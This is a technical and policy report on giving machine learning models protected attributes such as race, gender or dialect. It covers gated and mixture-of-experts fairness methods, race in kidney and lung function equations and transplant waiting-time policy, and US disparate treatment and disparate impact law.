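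On MOJI, equal weights removed the extra bias that gating introduced, but the gap was still about as large as the ordinary network's. If the group encoders had learned the whole correlation between dialect and sentiment, averaging them should have cancelled it. The shared encoder probably learned part of it too, by inferring dialect from the text, and averaging the group encoders doesn't change the shared one. Each group encoder also processes tweets in a dialect it wasn't trained on, which may add errors.

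On BIOS, equal weights narrowed the gap to well below the ordinary network's, at a cost of 1.5 points of accuracy.

### Using the other group's encoder

When the group is known, Han and colleagues let the designer choose, for each group, how much weight to give the other group's encoder. They tried many combinations of weights on the development set and, among those with acceptable accuracy, kept the one with the smallest gap.

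On MOJI, the chosen weight on the other dialect's encoder was 64% for tweets in one dialect and 99% for tweets in the second, so the second dialect's tweets hardly used their own encoder. On BIOS, the corresponding weights were 38% and 72%.

A model can treat people more fairly by processing their text as if they belonged to another group, possibly because this reverses the shift that their own group's encoder adds. If that encoder adds a shift of 1.39 towards the group's stereotype, giving the other encoder a weight of w changes the shift to 1.39 × (1 − 2w), which is −0.39 for a weight of 0.64 and −1.36 for a weight of 0.99. These negative shifts work against the stereotype, so they can offset the bias that remains in the shared encoder. Training on data skewed against the stereotype had much the same effect on the ungated network.

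The tuned weights are therefore weak evidence that group encoders contain useful knowledge about each group. On MOJI, the weights seem to have worked mainly as an adjustable correction for the spurious shift in the encoders. After balanced training removed that shift, Han and colleagues found no benefit from giving any weight to the other group's encoder.

Tuning doesn't require retraining, but it does require development data that have group labels and resemble the cases the model will be used on. If the development tweets had the same skew as the training tweets, weights that counteract the stereotype would look inaccurate, and the designer might reject them. If the correlation later changed, the weights could overcorrect.

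Small development sets are another risk. Han and colleagues report larger differences between development and test results on BIOS, where a tenth of the data would contain only about 140 rappers of either gender. Another of their soft-averaged models had a gap of 19.8 points on BIOS, slightly larger than the original gated model's.

### Discarding the group's contribution after training

If the group-specific part absorbs the spurious correlation in training, a designer can remove that part afterwards. *BAdd* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) does this for images. It adds a representation of the protected attribute to the network's representation during training, then removes the added representation and retrains the final layer.

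They explain this by the order in which a network learns. Suppose nearly every handwritten "3" has a red background. An ordinary network soon relies on the colour and classifies almost all the training images correctly. A training step that reduces this reliance improves predictions on the few exceptions but worsens them on many other images, so the next step reverses it. When the network receives the colour separately, it can still classify the typical images easily, so the remaining errors come mostly from the exceptions. Training on those errors leads the encoder to learn the shape of the digit.

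In one test, 99.9% of the training images of each digit had that digit's typical colour, while the test colours were random. Accuracy was 11.8% with ordinary training and 91.7% with BAdd. Concatenating the two representations instead of adding them gave 36.5%. Sarridis and colleagues argue that concatenation lets the classifier learn a separate weight for colour. If that weight is large, the predictions depend on colour, and if it is near zero, the model trains as it would in ordinary training.

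The method also improved results on CelebA, where the task was to predict gender while ignoring attributes such as heavy makeup. Accuracy on people who didn't fit the usual pattern rose from 86.7% to 92.7%. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* takes a similar approach, with a separate encoder for each attribute. It then drops these encoders and penalises training steps that would bring their information back. Both methods need attribute labels in training but not at prediction time.

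### When group labels are missing or wrong

Many organisations don't know the group of each person they classify. Hospitals may have to remove personal details before sharing patient data, and a speech recogniser usually has no record of a speaker's race. People may also decline to state their group or give a false one, especially if another group would get more accurate predictions.

A wrong label can make predictions much worse when the group-specific parts have learned real differences. In the surgeon example, it lowers a woman's probability of being a surgeon from 73% to 27%. But an error can help if those parts have learned a spurious correlation. In the MOJI calculation, the gated model recognises 36% of happy tweets in Standard American English, but it would recognise 96% if they carried the wrong dialect label. Random errors in 10% of the labels would reduce the calculated gap from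 59 to about 48 points.

Errors in the group labels send training examples to the wrong encoder, which is a particular problem for small groups. Suppose 200 of 10,000 people belong to a group, and 2% of all group labels are wrong. The group's encoder is then trained on 196 of its members and 196 of the other 9,800 people, so half its training examples come from outside the group.

Wrong group labels also make an audit understate the gap between groups. Each measured group is a mixture of the two real ones, so their true positive rates are closer together. If two groups have equally many members in a class and 15% of the group labels in each are wrong at random, a true gap of 20 points will appear to be 14.

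Inferring missing group labels from names or text tends to produce systematic errors. A detector is most likely to misclassify people who are unusual for their group, and a biased model often misjudges the same people. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* cites earlier findings that inferred labels can bias results. A designer who can't obtain reliable labels may do better with fixed averaging weights or a pooled model.

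### Groups that the model learns for itself

Another option is to learn the groups from the data. The method in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (DAFH) jointly trains a small neural network that sorts people into groups and a logistic regression for each group. DAFH does not use the protected attribute in training or at prediction time.

The training objective applies the guarantees of rationality and envy-freeness to the learned groups, so it rewards a division in which each group does best with its own classifier. During training, each person belongs partly to every group so that gradient descent can adjust the division gradually. A penalty keeps the groups similar in size, because without it the method tended to put most people in one group.

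The table gives the average accuracy over five random splits of the data, with two groups in each case.

| Prediction task | Recorded attribute | Pooled | Split by recorded attribute | DAFH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Race | 81.3% | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| Violent reoffending | Race | 81.4% | 79.9% | 81.9% |
| Credit risk | Sex | 70.7% | 65.9% | 74.2% |
| Bank deposit sales | Age | 88.9% | 88.8% | 90.2% |

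Splitting by the recorded attribute was less accurate than the pooled model on all four tasks, while DAFH was more accurate. However, DAFH's sorting network has a hidden layer, which makes DAFH more flexible than a single logistic regression, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from finding good groups. The researchers also chose DAFH's settings using the same fairness measure they report, which may make the results look better than they would on new data.

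The guarantees apply to the learned groups, so women or older people could still do worse than under a pooled model. The learned groups may also partly reproduce protected ones. In rearrest data, non-white men under 45 were much more common in one learned group than in the other.

*Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the protected attributes but restricts where they enter the model. In its mixture of experts, ROME-MoE, the router receives the attributes while the experts receive only the other features. Training minimises a weighted sum of the average loss and the loss of the worst-off learned group, with a weight of 5% on the worst-off group.

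ROME-MoE was tested on law school, crime and census data, using the squared error for the worst-off of several demographic groups. On the law school data, this error was 0.830 for an ordinary network without the protected attributes, 0.818 for one with them and 0.813 for the better version of ROME-MoE. On the census data, the ordinary network with the attributes did slightly better than ROME-MoE. In ROME-MoE, the attributes can still change a person's prediction by changing the mix of experts, and the router needs them for every new person.

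A linear version, ROME-EM, avoids this by using the same weighted average of the group models for everyone, much like soft averaging. It chooses the weights to guard against unfavourable mixes of the learned groups. In simulations, it reduced the worst-off group's squared error by about 11% compared with a pooled regression. On the real datasets, it sometimes learned nearly identical models for all groups or failed to reach a stable solution.

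### Letting users choose how much to remove

Gate adapters also leave a decision until prediction time, but they control erasure instead of choosing between groups. Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters*, add a small network after each layer of a language model. It calculates a number v for every number in the layer's output, then multiplies that output by:

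gate = 1 − log₂(ω + 1) / (1 + e^v)

The user can set ω anywhere from 0 to 1. At 0, every gate equals 1 and the adapter has no effect. If v is −2, the gate falls to 0.48 at ω = 0.5 and to 0.12 at ω = 1, where it suppresses most of the number it multiplies. The researchers first train the language model on its task with ω at 0, then train the adapter with ω at 1, using an adversary that tries to recover the protected attribute. Although the model never trains with intermediate values, the amount of recoverable information falls gradually as ω rises.

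With the adapter fully on, a new classifier could recover gender from BERT's representations of biographies 58.7% of the time, compared with 67.3% from those of an ordinary fine-tuned model and 50% by chance. The model with the adapter predicted occupations with 85.0% accuracy, and the ordinary model with 84.6%. In hate speech detection, the rate at which dialect could be recovered fell from 92.9% to 67.5% with no loss of accuracy. The dialect labels came from the same kind of statistical model as MOJI's, so they have the same weaknesses.

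The gap in true positive rates fell only slightly on these two tasks, and Masoudian and colleagues conclude that removing an attribute doesn't necessarily narrow the gap. They had already balanced the training data for both tasks, so there may have been less bias left to remove. As ω rose, the model also corrected its prediction for one female physician from "nurse" to "physician", but changed its prediction for another from "physician" to "nurse".

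An adjustable setting is easier to justify in web search, where the right amount of erasure depends on the query. Gender should matter little for a query about how to become a CEO, but it is relevant to one about early signs of pregnancy. On 215 queries, turning the adapter fully on raised a score for gender neutrality from 0.903 to 0.970 but lowered ranking quality from 0.234 to 0.168, on a scale where 1 means the first result is always relevant. Retraining the whole model to about the same neutrality lowered ranking quality to 0.079.

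The same setting could let an employer turn bias reduction off. Masoudian and colleagues warn of this danger in job recommendation.

Newer methods offer similar control over generative models. *DSO* (Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar et al., 2025) uses reinforcement learning to find changes to a model's internal activations that reduce bias, and users can adjust the trade-off between bias reduction and performance at prediction time. *Acmite* (2026) automates the choice by comparing each input with a collection of stereotype-related texts and turning on its adapter only if the input's similarity to the closest match exceeds a set threshold. This avoids changing the model's answers to unrelated questions, but the adapter could stay off for a biography that resembles none of those texts, even if gender affects the prediction.

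## What has group conditioning done in medicine?

Group conditioning has made some medical image classifiers more accurate for every group tested. Formulas that include a patient's race have a longer and more mixed record. In the United States, the race adjustment in a kidney function equation delayed Black patients' access to transplants. In a study of cancer risk, a race adjustment instead put more Black patients in the high-risk group, whose members are more likely to get screening.

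### Why the case is strongest in medicine

Some protected attributes carry diagnostic information. Xu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Rather Than Eliminating*, note that men are twice as likely as women to develop basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, and three times as likely to develop squamous cell carcinoma. Skin type affects how vulnerable a person is to ultraviolet light. A dermatologist would use these facts, and a classifier that can't use them has less information for making a diagnosis.

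Narrowing a gap by making results worse for every group is also hard to defend in medicine. Recognising one patient's cancer doesn't take a diagnosis away from anyone else, whereas an employer with one vacancy has to reject someone. Xu and colleagues tested FairAdaBN, which adapts a network's normalisation layers to the group. On one dataset, it reduced the gap in true positive rate between younger and older patients from 7.4 to 5.3 percentage points, but the rate fell in both groups, from 72.4% to 71.7% for younger patients and from 79.8% to 77.0% for older ones.

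### FairMoE: experts for each group in every layer

Xu and colleagues' model, FairMoE, replaces each convolutional layer of an image network with several parallel layers, or experts, one for each group. A small router in each layer uses the image features to select an expert. The model needs group labels for training but not for prediction, because the router works from the image.

To tie experts to groups, training rewards the mutual information between the group C and the chosen expert E:

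I(C; E) = Σ P(C_i, E_j) × ln[P(C_i, E_j) / (P(C_i) × P(E_j))]

With two equally large groups, this is 0 if the router ignores the groups, 0.37 if it sends 90% of each group to that group's expert, and 0.69 if it always does so. Hwang's FAMoE instead pushes its router towards using all experts equally.

Strict assignment would leave a small group's expert with few images to learn from, and a boundary at age 55 would separate patients of 54 and 56 who may have very similar skin. FairMoE therefore chooses experts at random, with probabilities that depend on the router's confidence s_k(x) that the image belongs to group k and on the group's size N_k:

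P(E_k | x) = (s_k(x) / N_k) / Σ_j (s_j(x) / N_j)

If light-skinned patients outnumber dark-skinned ones two to one and the router scores both groups equally for a photograph, the photograph goes to the dark-skin expert two thirds of the time. This gives the smaller group's expert more training images. A borderline patient's image can also pass through different groups' experts in different layers.

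Xu and colleagues tested FairMoE on two collections of skin images. Fitzpatrick-17k has 16,577 images of 114 conditions, which they divided into dark and light skin. ISIC 2019 has 25,331 images in eight diagnostic categories, which they divided into younger and older patients at age 55. The table uses these groups.

| Dataset | Model | F1, everyone | F1 by group | Gap in true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
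| Fitzpatrick-17k | Ordinary network | 0.468 | 0.490 / 0.449 | 0.043 |
| Fitzpatrick-17k | Separate output layers | 0.472 | 0.492 / 0.459 | 0.043 |
| Fitzpatrick-17k | FairMoE | 0.502 | 0.522 / 0.486 | 0.057 |
| ISIC 2019 | Ordinary network | 0.741 | 0.687 / 0.766 | 0.074 |
| ISIC 2019 | Separate output layers | 0.743 | 0.689 / 0.766 | 0.072 |
| ISIC 2019 | FairMoE | 0.767 | 0.725 / 0.788 | 0.051 |

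F1 rose for every group. On ISIC 2019, younger patients started out worse off and gained more, so the gap between age groups narrowed. On Fitzpatrick-17k, light skin had the lower true positive rate to begin with, despite supplying nearly two thirds of the images. Its rate rose by 2.9 points while the rate for dark skin rose by 4.3, so the gap grew from 4.3 to 5.7 points. That result passes a "do no harm" test because both groups improved, but it moves away from equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates.

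The source of the improvement is uncertain. Two experts per layer roughly double the number of parameters, and Xu and colleagues didn't compare FairMoE with an ordinary network of the same size or with a mixture of experts that ignores groups. They also don't report how much the results varied between training runs. Unlike FairSDE, FairMoE has no step that returns a group to the pooled model if its expert does worse.

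### One patient's kidney function, with and without race

Doctors used group-conditioned formulas long before they had group-conditioned networks. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) cites a count of at least 42 clinical calculators that use race or ethnicity. The kidney equations are among the best documented.

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) measures how much blood the kidneys filter, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size. Measuring it directly is difficult, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. A high creatinine level suggests that the kidneys are filtering poorly.

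NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference*, from the US government's kidney disease institute, gives the equation that most American laboratories used before 2021. For a man with a creatinine level above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, it is:

estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if he is Black

The 2021 replacement, from the National Kidney Foundation's *CKD-EPI Creatinine Equation (2021)*, keeps age and sex but drops race. For the same man, it is:

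estimated GFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

Suppose he is 50 and his creatinine level is 3.6. Since 3.6 / 0.9 = 4, the old equation gives 141 × 0.187 × 0.704 = 18.6. If he is Black, this is multiplied by 1.159, which raises it to 21.5. The new equation gives 142 × 0.189 × 0.733 = 19.7 whatever his race.

| Equation | Black man | Any other man |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 21.5 | 18.6 |
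| 2009, race factor left out | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| 2021 | 19.7 | 19.7 |

The difference matters because a patient who is not yet on dialysis can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant when the estimate falls to 20. Under the old equation, a 50-year-old Black man reached 20 at a creatinine level of about 3.8, and any other man of that age reached it at 3.4. Under the new equation, all 50-year-old men reach it at about 3.6.

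### Did removing race make the estimates fairer?

The race factor had a statistical basis, but researchers explained it badly. In the studies behind the equations, Black participants had higher average creatinine than others with the same kidney function. In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) trace the adjustment to a 1999 equation. Its creators attributed the difference to greater muscle mass, an explanation that Obayemi and colleagues reject as unsupported by evidence.

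NIDDK's *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy* compares the equations' estimates with directly measured GFR. A positive error in the table means the estimate is too high. The last column gives the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value. Cystatin C is another substance in the blood that laboratories can measure instead of creatinine or alongside it.

| Equation | Median error, Black / others | Within 30%, Black / others |
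|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race (2009) | +3.7 / +0.5 | 85.1% / 89.5% |
| Creatinine, without race (2021) | −3.6 / +3.9 | 87.2% / 86.5% |
| Cystatin C, without race (2012) | +0.1 / −0.7 | 84.6% / 88.9% |
| Both, without race (2021) | −0.1 / +2.9 | 90.5% / 90.8% |

Whether removing race from the creatinine equation made it fairer depends on the measure. Removing it increased the difference in median error between racial groups from 3.2 to 7.6, but nearly eliminated the difference in the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value.

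Overestimating kidney function can delay specialist care, while underestimating it can lead to an unnecessary diagnosis or too small a dose of a drug. The 2021 equation replaced an overestimate for Black patients with an underestimate of about the same size, and increased the overestimate for everyone else.

Adding cystatin C to the equation works better than either including or omitting race. It gives the equation information about the individual patient, so less of the error depends on group averages. NIDDK recommends using both creatinine and cystatin C tests when possible, especially when a patient is near a treatment threshold. However, *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations* notes that cystatin C tests are relatively expensive and not widely available.

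*Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* also cites an estimate that the 2021 equation lowers the number of US adults with chronic kidney disease from 29.6 to 26.9 million. The total falls because most adults aren't Black, and the equation raises their estimated kidney function. In a multiethnic Dutch cohort, *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* found that the 2021 equation led to more diagnoses among people of Ghanaian and African Surinamese origin and fewer among others. The old and new equations still agreed on at least 98.9% of people in each group.

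A race factor estimated in the United States may not suit other countries, but one British result is weak evidence for this. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate equations in people of self-reported black ethnicity* reports a factor of only 1.018 for a British sample. Its table labels this number an odds ratio for measured GFR, so it appears to describe how ethnicity varies with each unit of GFR, and such a number isn't comparable with the American factor of 1.159. The same paper found that Black participants had 13.8% more creatinine than white participants with the same measured GFR, which is close to what the American factor implies.

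### Giving back waiting time

US transplant hospitals had to stop using race-based estimates in July 2022. Patients already on the list had lost waiting time under the old equation, so a second policy required hospitals to correct their records. That policy took effect on January 5, 2023, according to *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* from HRSA, the US agency that oversees transplants.

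Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied 181,314 transplant candidates to measure the policy's effect. HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates had regained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time by June 2025. When the policy began, the transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, then declined slowly. The rate among other candidates didn't change significantly.

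The study compares trends before and after the policy, so other changes at the same time could have contributed to the increase. But Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* reports that the increase appeared both among Black patients listed before starting dialysis and among those listed after.

At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues found that only 109 of 274 eligible patients regained waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years and a maximum of 21. Another 104 regained none because the hospital couldn't find the old blood tests needed to prove their case. The rest had already received a transplant, left the list or died.

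Race also affected the supply of kidneys. The old donor risk index automatically gave Black donors' kidneys worse scores, as the National Kidney Foundation's *On the Path to KIDNEY EQUITY FOR ALL™* explains. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* found that hospitals used 71.5% of Black donors' kidneys after the 2024 rescoring removed race, up from 66.9% before. Their use of other donors' kidneys also rose, from 70.1% to 72.1%, so removing race may explain only part of the increase.

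The overall rate for Black donors' kidneys rose even though it fell within every band of risk scores. In the middle-to-high band, for example, it fell from 78.9% to 72.6%. But the new scores moved many kidneys into better bands, where hospitals use a larger share. The number in the best band rose from 300 to 711, while the number in the worst fell from 1,519 to 770. An audit that compared only kidneys with similar scores would not have shown the improvement.

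McGovern reports in *From Equation to Equity* (2026) that adoption of the race-free kidney equation is still uneven across health systems. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of medical specialties and institutions abandoning race-based tools.

### Lung function: a neutral formula can produce unequal scores

In lung tests, race affects what doctors consider normal. A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out in one second. Doctors compare the result with the volume expected of a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. The widely used GLI-2012 equations gave different expected volumes for different racial groups. Their 2022 replacement, GLI-Global, uses the same equations for all racial groups, calculated by weighting the data so that four racial groups count equally.

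Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculate that GLI-Global moves the expected volume for Black adults about 62% of the way towards the value for white adults. Suppose the old expected volumes were 3.0 litres for a Black man and 3.5 for a white man of the same age and height. The new expected volume would be about 3.3 litres for both. If each man blows out 2.6 litres, the Black man's score falls from 87% of the expected volume to 79%, while the white man's rises from 74% to 79%. A doctor who used a cut-off of 80% would now investigate the Black man's lungs as well as the white man's.

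The race-specific equations compared people with their own group, so average scores were similar across groups, which resembles demographic parity. Under a single standard, Black patients score lower on average, but a given score comes closer to meaning the same risk for each group. Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite a 2012 study by Burney and Hooper in which Black and white people with the same lung volume had the same risk of death. If a lower volume signals danger regardless of race, treating it as normal for Black patients can hide disease.

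The same change can harm job applicants. Some jobs, such as firefighting, require a minimum lung function score, and a common standard can exclude more Black applicants. To prevent this kind of discrimination, the US workplace safety agency required a race adjustment in 1978 for tests of workers exposed to cotton dust. A designer therefore needs to know how people will use the score before deciding whether to condition on race.

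Leaving race out also involves assumptions about why groups differ. If pollution, poverty and other harmful exposures caused 62% of the difference in lung volume, GLI-Global would correct for them exactly. Adibi, Sadatsafavi and others had earlier attributed only 26.3% of the difference between Black and white Americans to social causes. Their estimate could be too low if they couldn't measure every exposure, but the 62% came from the weighting of the groups, not from evidence about causes.

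Testing the equations against later deaths doesn't show which is right. GLI-2012 scores predicted death within ten years with an AUROC of 0.604, and GLI-Global scores with 0.640. A deliberately bad equation that used the same expected lung volume for everyone, regardless of age or height, reached 0.787. Its scores probably did well because they also reflected age, which predicts death but which a lung test should correct for.

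One alternative is to replace race with the characteristics it stands in for. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) proposes a method for searching for individual measurements that explain the differences between groups, then tests equations without race on data from the United States and Britain.

Doctors and the public seem to disagree about the change. Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that in one survey of 66 US lung specialists, 64% preferred race-averaged equations and 9% race-specific ones. In their own survey of 994 adults in 43 countries, 28.2% preferred GLI-Global and 40.0% GLI-2012. More respondents were comfortable with a medical calculator using race (75.3%) than postcode (47.1%), although many didn't see themselves in the racial categories in existing calculators.

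### When race makes up for poor records

Two medical societies have kept race in their calculators, for chest surgery and for fractures caused by osteoporosis, because they judged that removing it would reduce accuracy too much for underserved patients. Removing race can reduce accuracy when the same entry in a medical record is less reliable for one group than for another, according to *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024).

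A study of colorectal cancer among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States found that Black participants had slightly more cancer than white participants, but fewer reported a family history of it (5.9% against 8.4%) and more said they didn't know (7.2% against 4.4%). A reported family history raised the odds of cancer within ten years by 74% among white participants but made no detectable difference among Black participants.

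The researchers then compared a model that ignored race with one that used it in two ways. The second model could raise or lower every Black participant's predicted risk, and could also weight family history differently for Black and white participants. The table shows the odds of cancer relative to those of a white participant with no reported family history, all else being equal.

| Participant | Race-blind model | Race-adjusted model |
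|---|---|---|
| White, no reported family history | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| White, reported family history | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Black, no reported family history | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Black, reported family history | 1.26 | 1.40 |

The race-blind model underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated white participants' risk. Adding race corrected much of this. Black participants then made up 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk, up from 66.1%. The model's ability to rank people by risk hardly changed, with the AUROC rising from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants and from 0.612 to 0.613 among white participants.

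Poor records are probably only part of the explanation. Suppose 10% of people truly have a family history, it multiplies their risk by 1.8, and the records miss 40% of them. The missed people make up about 4% of those without a recorded history, so the measured risk ratio falls only slightly, to 1.74. Family history would look useless only if there were also many false reports or some other difference between the groups.

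Most of the change in who counts as high-risk also seems to come from the general adjustment of 1.38, since about 94% of Black participants reported no family history. Zink and colleagues say this adjustment probably reflects several causes, including unequal access to screening and care. Their main results held when they added income, education and insurance to the model and when they coded family history differently.

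### From one coefficient to a group encoder

The kidney equation's race factor is much simpler than a group encoder. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying by 1.159 adds 0.148 to every Black patient's score and leaves the weight on creatinine unchanged, whereas a group encoder can learn different features for its group. Experience with the kidney equation therefore can't show whether group encoders would find real diagnostic differences, or how often they would learn accidents of the data instead.

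Zink and colleagues' model is a closer comparison because it gives one feature a different weight in each group. But they chose that feature in advance, had a reason to expect its weight to differ, and had data from almost 78,000 people to estimate the difference. A group encoder has to learn differences across all features, often from far fewer patients.

If the race factor is removed from the old kidney equation without refitting the rest, the equation underestimates Black patients' kidney function more than the 2021 equation does. Removing a group encoder from a trained network could cause similar errors, because the shared encoder and the classifier were trained to work with it.

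Hospitals could also undo some of the harm from the kidney equation, because anyone can recalculate an old estimate from a patient's creatinine level, age and sex. Even so, missing blood tests prevented many corrections in Chicago. To recalculate a neural network's old diagnoses, a hospital would need the original images, the exact version of the model and a replacement it trusted.

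## Is it lawful to give a model the protected attribute?

Whether this is lawful depends on the attribute, the field and the country. In the United States, an employer or lender whose model uses race or sex in each decision is probably breaking the law, even if the aim is to reduce bias. Lenders may use age within limits, and the law is less restrictive about group-conditioned models in medicine. In the European Union, developers can sometimes process sensitive data to correct bias, but that permission probably doesn't cover using the data in every prediction.

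### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in employment, and courts recognise two forms of it. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. It includes deliberately using a proxy for that characteristic, such as the literacy tests for voters that Lipton and colleagues cite. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than others without adequate justification. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971.

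Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, describes the usual course of a disparate-impact case. Workers must first show that a specific policy caused a significant statistical disparity. The employer can answer that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose, but the workers can still win if they show a less discriminatory alternative exists.

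The classifier that missed a larger share of the female surgeons than of the male ones could lead to such a case. If a hospital invited only the surgeons the classifier recognised, it would invite qualified women at 77% of the rate for qualified men. Federal guidelines from 1978 treated a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

A gated model might narrow this difference, but only by processing women's and men's biographies differently, which exposes the hospital to a claim of disparate treatment even if its intentions are good. Lohaus and colleagues point to a 1991 amendment to Title VII that forbids "different cutoff scores" in employment tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, even for affirmative action. The amendment also forbids adjusting scores or otherwise altering test results on these grounds, so making the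 adjustment inside a group encoder probably wouldn't avoid the ban.

In the earlier hiring example, a company hired equal shares of women and men by using a cut-off of 0.4 for women and 0.5 for men. A man with a 45% chance of being qualified would lose to a woman with a 40% chance. The amendment forbids this kind of rule, although Lipton and colleagues proved that group-specific cut-offs are the most accurate way to equalise hiring rates. Age isn't on the amendment's list, but a separate federal law restricts age discrimination at work.

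### Technical measures with legal names

Computer scientists often use "disparate treatment" for any model that takes the protected attribute as an input and "disparate impact" for any difference in selection rates. Lipton and colleagues call the technical criteria "treatment parity" and "impact parity" instead, because a model can meet either one and still be unlawful.

A classifier that identifies surgeons perfectly still fails impact parity because most surgeons are men, but an employer who needs surgeons has an obvious justification for selecting them. A model that rejects applicants with long hair satisfies treatment parity, but an employer who chose that feature to keep women out would still be guilty of disparate treatment.

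A true positive rate gap of zero doesn't prove that a model is lawful, and a large gap doesn't prove that it is unlawful.

Wang and colleagues use "disparate treatment" in the technical sense when they compare group-blind and separate classifiers. They note that disparate treatment can be illegal in hiring but legal and ethical in healthcare, where it can make predictions more accurate.

### Is it enough to use the attribute only in training?

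Many machine learning papers assume that using a model can't be disparate treatment if the model doesn't receive the protected attribute at prediction time. Some legal scholarship partly supports this assumption. As Lohaus and colleagues summarise it, *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that fairness methods used during training are less likely to count as disparate treatment than later changes to one group's scores. Kroll and colleagues call designing for nondiscrimination from the start "the safest path that decision makers can take".

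Their argument draws on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven acted unlawfully when it discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam after white candidates did better than others. Changing the outcome after seeing the results by race differs from designing a fair exam beforehand, and Lipton and colleagues agree that training-only methods resemble designing a fair exam.

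Lipton and colleagues object that a model given the protected attribute only during training can still use it covertly at prediction time. Suppose a function g can work out the attribute z from the other features x, so that z = g(x). Any rule f(x, z) that uses the attribute is equivalent to f(x, g(x)), which uses only the other features. Both rules make the same decision about everybody, so Lipton and colleagues consider the second no less legally suspect. They also argue that developers have a perverse incentive to add features that reveal people's gender, even ones irrelevant to the job, because these can make a training-only method work better.

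Lohaus and colleagues turn this objection into a legal argument about the networks in their experiments, which behaved much like networks with a separate cut-off for each group. The argument has three steps:

1. Inferring a person's group and then acting on it can be disparate treatment. Their example is *Hunt v. Cromartie* (1999), a dispute over whether the designers of a voting district had used location as a proxy for race.
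2. Courts accept indirect evidence of intent. In *Troupe v. May Department Stores* (1994), a federal appeals court said that a worker can show that "similarly situated" colleagues outside the protected group systematically received better treatment.
3. If a group-blind network makes nearly the same decisions as a model that openly adjusts scores by group, the same evidence counts against both.

Suppose a model adds 0.5 to every woman's score and subtracts 0.5 from every man's, then accepts anyone above zero. Everyone whose original score lies between −0.5 and 0.5 is accepted if female and rejected if male. Lohaus and colleagues regard people with the same original score as similarly situated, so the men in this range probably lost out because of their gender. They can't prove this for any one man, because retraining a network from a different random start also changes some decisions.

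An employer could reply that people with equal scores aren't similarly situated if the original model learned from biased decisions. In the earlier example, a company promoted men after five years and women only after ten. A model trained on its records would give equal scores to a man with five years of experience and a woman with ten, so those scores are a poor measure of merit. Lohaus and colleagues accept this defence only when the labels are known to be biased and don't directly measure performance.

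Other scholars take stricter or more permissive views. Jason Bent argues in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2019) that combining racial data with a fairness constraint shows an intent to treat races differently, even if the data are used only in training. Deborah Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that using a protected attribute in the decision itself can sometimes be acceptable, because disparate treatment depends on intent. Pauline Kim objects in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) to the assumption that every use of race to remove bias discriminates against someone and therefore needs a special justification.

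Lohaus and colleagues take a position between Kroll and Bent, and think the answer depends on how each system behaves. They see the greatest risk where an ordinary model would select the groups at very different rates and the designer strongly enforces demographic parity. Methods that make a model about equally accurate for every group seem safer to them. Their view favours equal opportunity over demographic parity as a training goal. But none of the court cases in the debate involved machine learning, so it is hard to predict how a judge would treat a neural network.

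### US federal policy since April 2025

The Trump administration has largely stopped enforcing the law on disparate impact, while the ban on disparate treatment remains in force. President Trump's Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), directs all agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, including those under Title VII. The stated reason is that the threat of liability "all but requires" businesses to consider race and balance their results. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights replies in *Trump's Executive Order* that the order fundamentally misunderstands the law.

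The Department of Justice (2025) then removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers organisations receiving federal money. The department argues that an organisation that fears liability has to measure its results by race and may then treat racial groups differently to even out those results, which the Constitution forbids unless the use of race passes a very demanding test. A designer who measures a racial gap and adds group encoders to close it follows much the same steps.

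The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private plaintiffs can't sue under these regulations, so enforcement depended on the government. The Department of Transportation has made the same change to its regulations. The Education Department followed in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

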